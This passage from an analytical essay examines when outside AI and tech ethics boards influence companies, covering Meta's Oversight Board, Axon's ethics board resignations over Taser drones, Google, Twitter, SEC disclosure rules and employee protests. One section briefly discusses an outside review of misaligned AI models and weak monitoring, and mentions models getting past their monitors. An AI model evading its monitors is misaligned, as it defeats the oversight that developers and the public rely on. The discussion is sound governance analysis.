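Yoshino asks what the alternative would be. He says the board sees only a small part of Meta's operations, but nobody else outside the company sees even that much. He responds to the charge that the board protects Meta from regulation by saying that he has seen no evidence of this and that the European Union passed its Digital Services Act anyway. His first point is strong, but the second is weaker because a law can pass and still be milder than it would otherwise have been, and nobody has the evidence to say whether this one was.

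Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who watched Meta set up the board and co-hosted the podcast, gives an explanation for its influence that has little to do with fear of bad publicity. Senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the board told her they had come to like it. It consults widely, thinks through awkward questions and gives the policy staff a reasoned answer. In the model's terms, the board lowers C by doing work that Meta would otherwise have to do itself. That may explain much of the advice Meta takes, and why the board does worst when it asks for something Meta's leadership has decided against.

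### Who pays for the criticism

Meta funds the board through a trust and can't take back money it has already put in. This protects the board from sudden punishment, but Meta can still stop contributing.

In July 2022 Meta committed $150 million to the Oversight Board over three years. In 2024 it confirmed a further $30 million to cover operations through 2027. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's budget significantly that year and signalled more cuts for the next two. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

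In May, Meta agreed to fund the Oversight Board through 2028. Carozza's announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, says Meta also renewed its promise to answer recommendations publicly. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, gives the sum as $13 million. These payments top up money already in the trust, so they aren't annual budgets, but the trend in funding is clear enough.

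Platformer's sources also mentioned Meta's need to save money for AI data centres and its shift from human moderators to automated systems, so this was not simply revenge for criticism. Still, members write their opinions knowing that Meta will decide in 2028 whether the board continues.

Publishing has cost the board money in another way. The board had hoped that other platforms would join and share the expense, but Yoshino says people at those companies told him they loved the opinions and saw no reason to sign up when they could read them for free. They were also reluctant to join something that seemed to be under Meta's control. Companies that had considered creating their own boards told Klonick more bluntly that their reputations were not bad enough to need one.

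### Does bad publicity change AI products?

The Oversight Board's record can't show what effect publicity has, because the board makes all its recommendations to Meta in public and there are no private ones to compare them with. The best comparison comes from an older case that didn't involve a board.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could guess people's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The results were widely covered in the press, which was embarrassing for the companies.

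Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The three original companies had all released better versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's rates were 31.4% and 22.5%, about as high as those of the first three companies before the publicity.

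This is good evidence that naming a company can change its product within a year, though five companies make a small sample. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't compare those companies' rates of improvement with those of the three targets. The targets might also have improved anyway.

The result may not carry over to a recommendation to delay a profitable model. The fault was a single number that outsiders could easily recheck, and customers prefer accurate software, so fixing it cost the companies little and may have gained them sales. A recommendation to delay has none of these advantages. After Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon too, it disputed their methods and went on selling facial recognition to the police. It paused those sales only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, when the audit was far from the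 only pressure on it.

### A panel with the right to publish

DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has tried something close to a safety board that publishes its advice. In 2016 it set up a health division and appointed an Independent Review Panel of unpaid public figures to scrutinise it. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel could question staff, commission outside checks and publish an annual report.

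They had a lot to examine, because the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without most of them knowing. The records were for Streams, an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury.

In its first report, in July 2017, the panel criticised the original agreement with the hospitals and said that DeepMind should have done more to involve the public. A security firm the panel had hired found only minor weaknesses in DeepMind's systems. But journalists had exposed the deal over a year earlier, and DeepMind had since replaced the agreement with a new one, which it published. Two days before the report, the UK's data protection regulator had also ruled that the hospitals had broken the law by sharing the records. Much of the repair was therefore already under way when the panel reported, because others had forced it.

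The panel's second report, in June 2018, was more original. It warned that DeepMind Health could gain excessive monopoly power, and it pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent. Five months later Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. DeepMind disbanded the panel, saying that a body designed for a British health business would not suit a global one.

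The right to publish had worked as intended, and the panel had publicly identified the most important question. But the panel had no means of influencing the answer, and it could not publish a third report on what happened next.

### When only the company knows

At the other extreme, Microsoft's Aether committee gave its advice internally. Microsoft formed it in 2017 from its own senior staff to advise the leadership on difficult uses of AI. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, one of the company's leading researchers, told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that the committee's work had led Microsoft to cut off "significant sales" and to limit what some other customers could do with its products.

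If that is accurate, Aether achieved more than most public boards have. Giving up revenue is evidence that a company takes advice seriously, and little on Meta's list of accepted recommendations looks as expensive. But Horvitz did not identify the customers or the sums involved, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft refused a huge contract with a secret police force or a few small deals it had never much wanted. They also can't see how often the leadership overruled the committee.

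A committee like this does little to help a company win the public's trust, since a less scrupulous competitor could make the same claims. It may still be enough for a company that only wants good advice.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. Engineers speak more freely about a half-finished product when they don't expect their words to be published. Some details would be dangerous to release, such as exactly how a model got past its monitors. Executives also give way more easily in private, as Schelling's advice about face-saving excuses would suggest.

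A company may share less information with a board that publishes its advice. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta often hesitates to hand over data, citing privacy and security, although it has become more forthcoming over time.

One compromise is to let reviewers see confidential evidence and publish their verdict on it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for Anthropic in October 2026. METR is an outside reviewer, not a safety board, but a board could copy the arrangement. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less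 credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

METR then called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Most companies would dislike such criticism, and METR could make it without revealing any secrets.

The most useful passage concerns examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have worked out for themselves that the public version was too favourable, and they still have to take METR's word for how much weaker the monitoring is.

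## When does the resignation of board members change a decision?

Board members whose advice a company has ignored can resign and say why. In June 2022 nine members of the AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, resigned over a plan to put armed drones in schools, and the company paused the plan. Members of safety boards at Google and Twitter also left publicly, but both companies closed their boards. Axon is the best evidence that resignations can affect a product, though the case is less encouraging on close examination.

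### A year's work on one pilot

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to most American police forces. It set up the board in 2018 and filled it with academics, lawyers, activists and former police leaders. The board could only advise, but Axon took some of its advice. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the company had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. (The Policing Project is a centre at New York University's law school, founded by the board's chair, Barry Friedman.)

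In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent the next year on it. Members quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests, and then concentrated on the one they found most persuasive, stopping an armed person without using a gun. Officers often use guns in these encounters because a Taser reaches 25 feet at most. A drone could carry the Taser close enough while the officer stayed back, and the person might survive.

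The board first designed the safest pilot program it could. A human would have to decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the rules allowed firing it. Police would need permission from elected lawmakers, and the public would be able to watch video of each incident. The members then voted on whether such a program should go ahead.

They also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce violence, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three of the studies provided much evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they received Tasers, and they did not use their guns less often. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for them. In Las Vegas, officers did choose Tasers over more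 severe force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight opponents accepted that the drones might save lives and that Axon was willing to add safeguards, but they had doubts about the police. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and if the pilot succeeded, Axon could sell the drone to agencies much less careful than those in the trial. One study found that in an average year, Florida police agencies employed just under 1,100 officers who had previously been fired.

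The members knew that Axon might run the pilot anyway. They had begun work on a public report, which was due that autumn.

### From the announcement to the pause

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, had described a drone stopping such an attack in a 2019 book, and after the shooting he decided to build one. News reports disagree on whether Axon backed down before or after the resignations, so the order of events matters.

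- **Tuesday 31 May.** An Axon employee emailed Friedman to tell him that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, as Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reported, and Friedman called an emergency meeting that night.
- **Thursday 2 June.** Axon announced that it had begun development, with a working demonstration due in 2023 and a full product in 2024. Near the end of a long press release, it mentioned that most of the board had voted against a police version. Its shares rose nearly 6%. Hours later, after a wave of criticism, it tweeted the board's objections in full.
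- **Saturday 4 June.** By now Protocol was reporting that members were discussing whether to leave.
- **Sunday 5 June.** Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer on the board, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day Axon said it was pausing the project, according to Dastin and Dave (2022), in *Axon halts Taser drone work*.
- **Monday 6 June.** The nine published their statement and announced their immediate resignation.

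Axon paused its Taser drone project before any board members had formally resigned. Reuters and Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022), in Fortune, put the pause on Sunday, although an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, dates it to Monday. Axon already knew that some members were leaving, because in the statement announcing the pause, Smith regretted that they had "chosen to withdraw" before he could answer their questions.

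It is harder to say whether Axon would have paused without the resignations. Friedman and colleagues write that it acted in light of them, while Smith credited "feedback" in general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged people to object on social media, and EFF (2022) thanked them afterwards for helping to stop the plan. One of its lawyers was among the nine who resigned, in a personal capacity. The resignations came on the fourth day of a public outcry, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the outcry.

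Axon also had little to lose by pausing (C was small in the model), because it had no product to withdraw and no customers to disappoint. Police Magazine reported that Smith soon said the delivery date had only expressed what might be possible and was not a launch timeline. A company with a finished product and a year of orders would have had much more to lose.

### Who left and who stayed

The Axon AI Ethics Board had twelve members when the nine resigned. The former members gave that number in their later account, and it matches the vote of eight to four. Some sources give eleven, which was correct in 2019, when the board published its first report. Others give thirteen, a number that comes from the Policing Project's press release on the day of the resignations, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

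The list of those who stayed also supports a total of twelve members, since nine resigned and only three others are named. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* counts four people who did not sign the statement but names only Carmen Best and Charlie Beck, former police chiefs of Seattle and Los Angeles, and Warren Stanley, a former head of the California Highway Patrol.

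None of the three seems to have explained publicly why they stayed, but their views on the drone are a likely reason. Smith said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported it. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser, cast the fourth vote in favour but still resigned. If Stanley voted with the chiefs, all eight opponents resigned, along with one supporter.

Jordan-McBride's resignation may be the most informative of the nine because she had wanted the pilot to go ahead, whereas a critic of police drones would have been expected to resign. She told The Record, in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, that the schools plan felt "fanciful" and like an emotional response that nobody had thought through. She wondered whether Axon meant to put a drone in every school in America.

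The nine objected to how Axon had made the decision as well as to the drone, so she could leave alongside people who had outvoted her. They wrote that they had joined knowing they could only advise, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time Axon had not asked for it, despite promising to consult the board before making such a decision. The board had never assessed drones in schools. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned, told WIRED that the real disappointment was that Axon went public before the board could set out its objections.

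A broken promise to consult the board is a good reason for a joint resignation, because members can agree that it happened even when they disagree about the product. It is also easy to explain to a reporter.

### What Axon did next

After the resignations, Axon disbanded the board, so the three members who had stayed lost their seats too. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but an executive vice president of the company led it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. A year later, The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, and could find no public reports by the new council.

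Axon has since made the council's 2023 year-end report available. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council looks at only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The council still existed in April 2026, when Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) listed it as a source of advice to the board of directors.

Axon kept exploring the idea despite the announced pause. By January 2023 Smith was again talking to teachers and school boards about it, and he showed new drone technology at a company conference in Las Vegas. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and a long way off. In July 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. Two months later it told The Markup that it was still exploring an armed drone but had nothing for sale.

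In October 2025 Axon's president, Josh Isner, was apparently still describing much the same plan. TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that he imagined drones with Tasers on school roofs, with police deciding when to fire. But in June 2026 EFF still called the project paused. Both accounts may be right if Axon wants the product but has not yet brought it to market.

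Axon has meanwhile expanded its drone business. On 5 November 2026 it announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, a large American supplier of police drones, and will become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies' joint service sends drones to emergencies, which is very different from using them to shoot at people. But Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said this year that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. If Axon seriously returns to the Taser drone, it will have no trouble finding an aircraft to carry the weapon.

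Four and a half years is still a long delay for a product that Axon had hoped to finish in 2024. For much of that time nobody else offered schools anything similar, but that has changed. EFF reported in June that a company called Campus Guardian Angel would run pilot programs in Georgia and Florida with drones that can crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that in October Deltona High School in Florida became the first to try anti-shooter drones, which carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel.

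The resignations could hold back only Axon, the company that had given these people board seats. The board had foreseen part of this problem when it discussed whether Axon, as the market leader, would set a high standard by going first or would encourage careless competitors to follow.

The resignations don't seem to have hurt Axon's business either. Its revenue grew from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025. Friedman had spent years trying to convince the company that its real customer was the community, not the police, but the police sign the contracts. The people most upset by the resignations had mostly never bought anything from Axon.

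### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members were unpaid, could only advise and were to meet four times that year (Coles, 2019, *The Industry's Growing Artificial Intelligence Ethics Challenges*).

Within a week one of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not serve, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work. The greater pressure came from a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,300 people, many of them Google employees, signed it because they objected to her record on gay and transgender rights and on immigration, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board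 after a week*. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose drone company had worked with the US military.

Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

No product changed as a result, but neither Acquisti nor the petitioners had asked Google to alter or delay anything it was building. The employees wanted James removed, and Google met that demand by dissolving the whole group, which had not yet advised it on anything. Google kept its internal review council of senior staff.

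Google had created the council to gain trust, but within days it was reducing trust in the company. The council had not yet given any advice that Google could follow to fix this. Closing the council was the quickest way to stop the bad publicity, and it also ruled out further resignations.

### HireVue and Twitter

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews. Early versions analysed applicants' faces as well as their words. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, resigned from HireVue's advisory board, partly because of the facial analysis. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the feature.

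Venkatasubramanian may well have helped to persuade people at HireVue, but his resignation alone did not force the change. The company had other possible reasons to make it. In late 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, and the press had been critical for years. HireVue said that its analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that their faces added little to its predictions. If so, the company lost little accuracy by giving up facial analysis.

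Twitter was less tolerant of its advisers. Its Trust and Safety Council consisted of around 100 outside groups and experts who advised on problems such as harassment, suicide and child abuse. The council dealt more with moderating posts than with AI, but like most AI safety boards, it had no legal power. On 8 December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, three members resigned and said publicly that users' safety and wellbeing were getting worse. Musk replied by accusing the council of failing to act against child exploitation.

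Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before its members were due to meet company staff. The three resignations did not change Twitter's policy. Musk had bought Twitter intending to loosen its moderation, and he evidently cared little about the approval of people who had helped shape the old rules. With L that low, even thirty resignations would hardly have mattered.

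### What a listed company must disclose

Directors who resign have an advantage over all these advisers, because US law can force the company to say why they left. A company with publicly traded shares must report a director's resignation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within four business days. It does so under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events.

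If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices" and an executive officer knows this, the company must also describe the disagreement. If the director has written a letter about the dispute, the company must file that too. It must show the director what it has written and file any reply, so it can't easily present a resignation in protest as one made for personal reasons.

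Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, tested the limits of this rule in 2006. Its chair, Patricia Dunn, had ordered an investigation into leaks from the board, and investigators had obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by impersonating them. Tom Perkins, a well-known venture capitalist, resigned from the board in protest at how the company had handled the matter. HP reported that he had left but gave no reason, because its lawyers thought he had quarrelled with the chair and not with the company's policies.

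Perkins pressed for a correction, and HP disclosed his reasons for resigning that September. The scandal that followed led Dunn to resign within weeks and Congress to hold hearings. The SEC later found that HP should have disclosed the disagreement in its first filing. Perkins was rich, angry and persistent, and a less determined director might have let that filing stand.

The rule also reveals little when a director leaves without mentioning a disagreement, because the company then has to report only the departure and its date. Many unhappy directors prefer to go quietly, so researchers have looked at unexpected departures whether or not the director complained. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, found that share prices fell when independent directors left US companies unexpectedly. Those companies later performed worse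 and were more likely to correct their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits.

To test whether losing a good director harms a company, the three economists compared companies whose directors had left with companies whose directors had died, since a death is unlikely to be related to a company's prospects. The comparison suggested that directors mostly leave because they see trouble coming, and that their leaving does not cause it. A resignation can therefore be a useful warning to investors. But the trouble tended to arrive anyway, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent something by resigning.

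A company does not have to make an Item 5.02 filing when an adviser resigns, because the rule covers only directors and certain senior executives. Shareholders have an interest in knowing why a director they elected has left, but a safety board member is legally closer to a consultant. Axon was a listed company in 2022, yet the rule did not require it to report that it had lost three-quarters of its ethics board. Investors found out because Abd-Almageed spoke to Reuters and the nine members who resigned published a statement.

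They could speak freely partly because Axon had made the mistake of announcing the school drone. All nine had signed agreements not to disclose unannounced products, but they could discuss what Smith had revealed. If Axon had developed the drone quietly, they might have been able to say little more than that they had resigned.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it must disclose the disagreement if a director resigns over safety, including a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are not directors, so Item 5.02 of Form 8-K does not by itself require the company to explain why one of them leaves.

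### Stay or leave?

The usual argument for staying is that the company will replace anyone who leaves with someone more compliant. Axon's case supports this. The company replaced a board that had an independent chair and published regularly with a council that was led by a company executive and reviewed a narrower range of products. The change ended any influence of the kind that had kept facial recognition off body cameras. Danielle Citron, another law professor who resigned, had found it gratifying that Axon wanted the old board's opinion on such questions.

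However, a respected person who stays lends the company trust that it may not deserve. Friedman told The Record that outsiders had often attacked members for working with Axon at all. After the board collapsed, people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to him that it was good he had done the work and that he had stopped when he did. They evidently thought that his presence had benefited Axon, and that the company should no longer have that benefit after the drone announcement.

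Both arguments depend on who replaces the member who resigns. She gives up only the difference between her influence and her successor's, so the public loses little if the company appoints someone just as stubborn. The company also loses only the difference between the trust she brought it and the trust her successor brings. The worst successor is someone famous and agreeable, who gives the company as much credibility as she did but opposes it less. An obscure, agreeable successor is less worrying if journalists notice the change, as The Markup did at Axon, but most companies' advisory councils don't get that attention.

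Members who stay may not keep their influence. Axon, Google and Twitter each closed the whole board within days or weeks of the first resignations, and the members who wanted to stay had no say. Anyone planning to resign should probably talk to her colleagues first, since her resignation may end their membership too.

Smith defended the Axon board's lack of power on principle. He said he had filled it with people sceptical of the police because his company makes tools for the police. If the board had governed the company, he said, he would have needed to balance it with members friendlier to law enforcement, and it would have lost its purpose. The argument has some merit, because a board of critics without a veto may well give more useful advice than a balanced board with one. But it works only if the company listens to the critics before it decides. Abd-Almageed, by contrast, told WIRED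 that a company should not develop a product its ethics board has called problematic.

The nine members who resigned from Axon's board had in effect based their decision on whether the company still consulted them, which was a sensible test. They stayed for years while Axon asked for their views, even though it sometimes rejected their advice, because they could still hope to win the next argument. They left when Axon stopped asking, since staying would have given them very little influence and Axon would have gone on using their names.

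## When does the threat of many employees leaving give a board influence?

Losing many researchers can harm an AI developer more than losing a few part-time advisers. When nine advisers resigned from Axon's board, the company's engineers could carry on working. A developer that loses fifty researchers may have to postpone its next model, because few people can train a leading model and replacements need months to learn the work. Rivals will hire the departing researchers within days and may soon be using what they know.

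But a safety board does not control the company's staff. It benefits from their power only if they learn what it advised, agree with it and care enough to put their jobs at risk. Most employees won't meet all three conditions, and none will if the company keeps the advice confidential. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and its board objects to a launch. If 60% of them hear about the objection, 40% of those agree with it, and 5% of those who agree would leave over it, the company loses 24 people. Replacing them at $5 million each would cost $120 million, which is more than the $40 million cost of the delay in the earlier chatbot example.

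A company can tell staff that it overruled its board without revealing the confidential details. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) describes a plan for this that he wrote while a researcher there. A seven-seat review body would have privately advised Google's chief executive and chief scientist on sensitive contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any overrides. The two leaders could have closed the body only after giving notice and revealing its unresolved findings. Google never told Turner what it thought of the plan, and it signed the contract that worried him.

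### Where the power comes from

Belfield attributes the early successes of activism by AI workers to a shortage of AI specialists and to the culture these specialists shared because they attended the same few conferences and read the same papers.

He then finds that most of the conditions labour economists use to judge bargaining power favour AI workers. Online products need constant upkeep, so a company can't keep selling from stock during a dispute, the way a car maker might. A company that serves the public, like Google, is more exposed to bad publicity than one with a few large clients, like the data company Palantir. AI workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Their main weakness was that few belonged to a union and many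 had signed confidentiality agreements.

Belfield expected the shortage of talent to ease as universities trained more people, unless demand grew just as fast. He also thought a larger workforce might share fewer values.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, likewise points to workers' rare skills and their freedom to move. Reis adds that engineers have some influence even if they never threaten to quit, because their choices affect what a system can do and whose values it reflects. The position paper relies largely on earlier research, including Belfield's, and Reis acknowledges that AI workers' resistance seemed to have lessened in recent years. Resistance had grown again within months of the paper's publication in November 2025.

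### Project Maven

The best-known success is the employee protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and by April about 3,000 employees had signed a letter opposing it. Roughly 4,000 eventually signed, and several people resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles promising not to build weapons, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

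The signatories made up nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Alphabet, Google's parent, so L in the model was large. C was small because Google had little to lose at first. A senior executive told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although the company had hoped that more military work would follow.

The employees changed what Google did, but they did not stop the Pentagon's project. Other companies took over the work, and Maven has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

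In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By then Google had also become less tolerant of employee protests. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it shares with Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

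### OpenAI, November 2023

The clearest demonstration of employees' power came at OpenAI, where they used it to defeat a board of directors.

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose directors controlled its business arm. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no vote. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

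Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

On Monday morning, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back, and that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. By that evening more than 700 had signed, over 90% of the staff. Sutskever was among them and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

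Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board of directors. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

Nobody had seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but if they had insisted on it, they could have ended up with legal control of a company that had almost no employees.

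The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had made it so easy to carry out. An employee who resigns on principle normally gives up a salary and has to look for work. OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft together and kept their colleagues and chief executive, and Microsoft's chief technology officer promised that week to match their pay. In the model, q was close to 1 and L was almost the whole company.

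Many employees also stood to make large sums if Altman returned and might have lost them if he didn't. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead a few months later.

Many of the 700 people who signed were loyal to Altman, and the directors had barely explained their decision, so even an employee who worried a great deal about safety had little reason to side with them. Toner later said that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse unless Altman came back at once, and that some feared retaliation. Nobody can now separate loyalty and fear from self-interest, so it would be unfair to conclude that employees signed for the money.

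A safety board that recommends delaying a lucrative model and hopes for staff support is asking employees to act against the value of their own shares. They may do so if they understand the danger, but it is unlikely if they have never heard the board's reasons.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits from its military contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on weapons that kill without a human operator. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Employees at other companies then tried to stop their employers from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused.

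Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that nearly 1,000 current and former Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", and had to verify themselves with a company email address. The signatories thought the government was playing the two companies off against each other, which works only while each fears that the other will give in. Labour groups that say they represent more than 700,000 tech workers made a similar demand. Futurism's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration* reported that Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. The next day, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said it protected those limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

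At Google, Alex Turner concluded that another petition would not be enough. He thought the company wouldn't much care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive the work of whole teams. He thought he might need ten of these people or only one, and he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and several senior employees privately agreed to back him if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

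Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, a bold step for an executive of a competitor. But Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave, an inference from the lack of binding restrictions in the final contract. Dean could also have made a threat that failed. He left Google in August to start a company and has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They warned that the wrong decision would do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation (Financial Express, *‘We call on you, Sundar’*, 2026). Google signed a military deal within hours. Under the contract, Google's AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful military operations.

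A letter from Google employees succeeded with 4,000 signatures in 2018, but one with 600 failed eight years later. The smaller number is part of the reason, since Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees and 600 is roughly 0.3% of them. The later letter also asked Google to refuse a Pentagon deal without saying that anyone would leave if it didn't. And Google had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, because deals of this kind were worth up to $200 million each and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that said no.

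Unhappy employees also had fewer places to go. By early May, the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), and Anthropic was the obvious exception. Changing jobs does little to resolve an engineer's moral objection to a contract if every likely employer has accepted the same one.

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier, and that the employees' signatures on the court brief had added to their worries. The protests' organisers may not have expected this effect on a customer. These officials took Google's staff seriously, perhaps more so than Google's management did.

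### A union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's British employees have since turned to labour law. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of them were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. In May 2026, 98% of the union's members at DeepMind voted to ask the company to recognise it and another union, Unite. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its weapons pledge. They were also using their bargaining power to seek a right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body, which would be something like a safety board.

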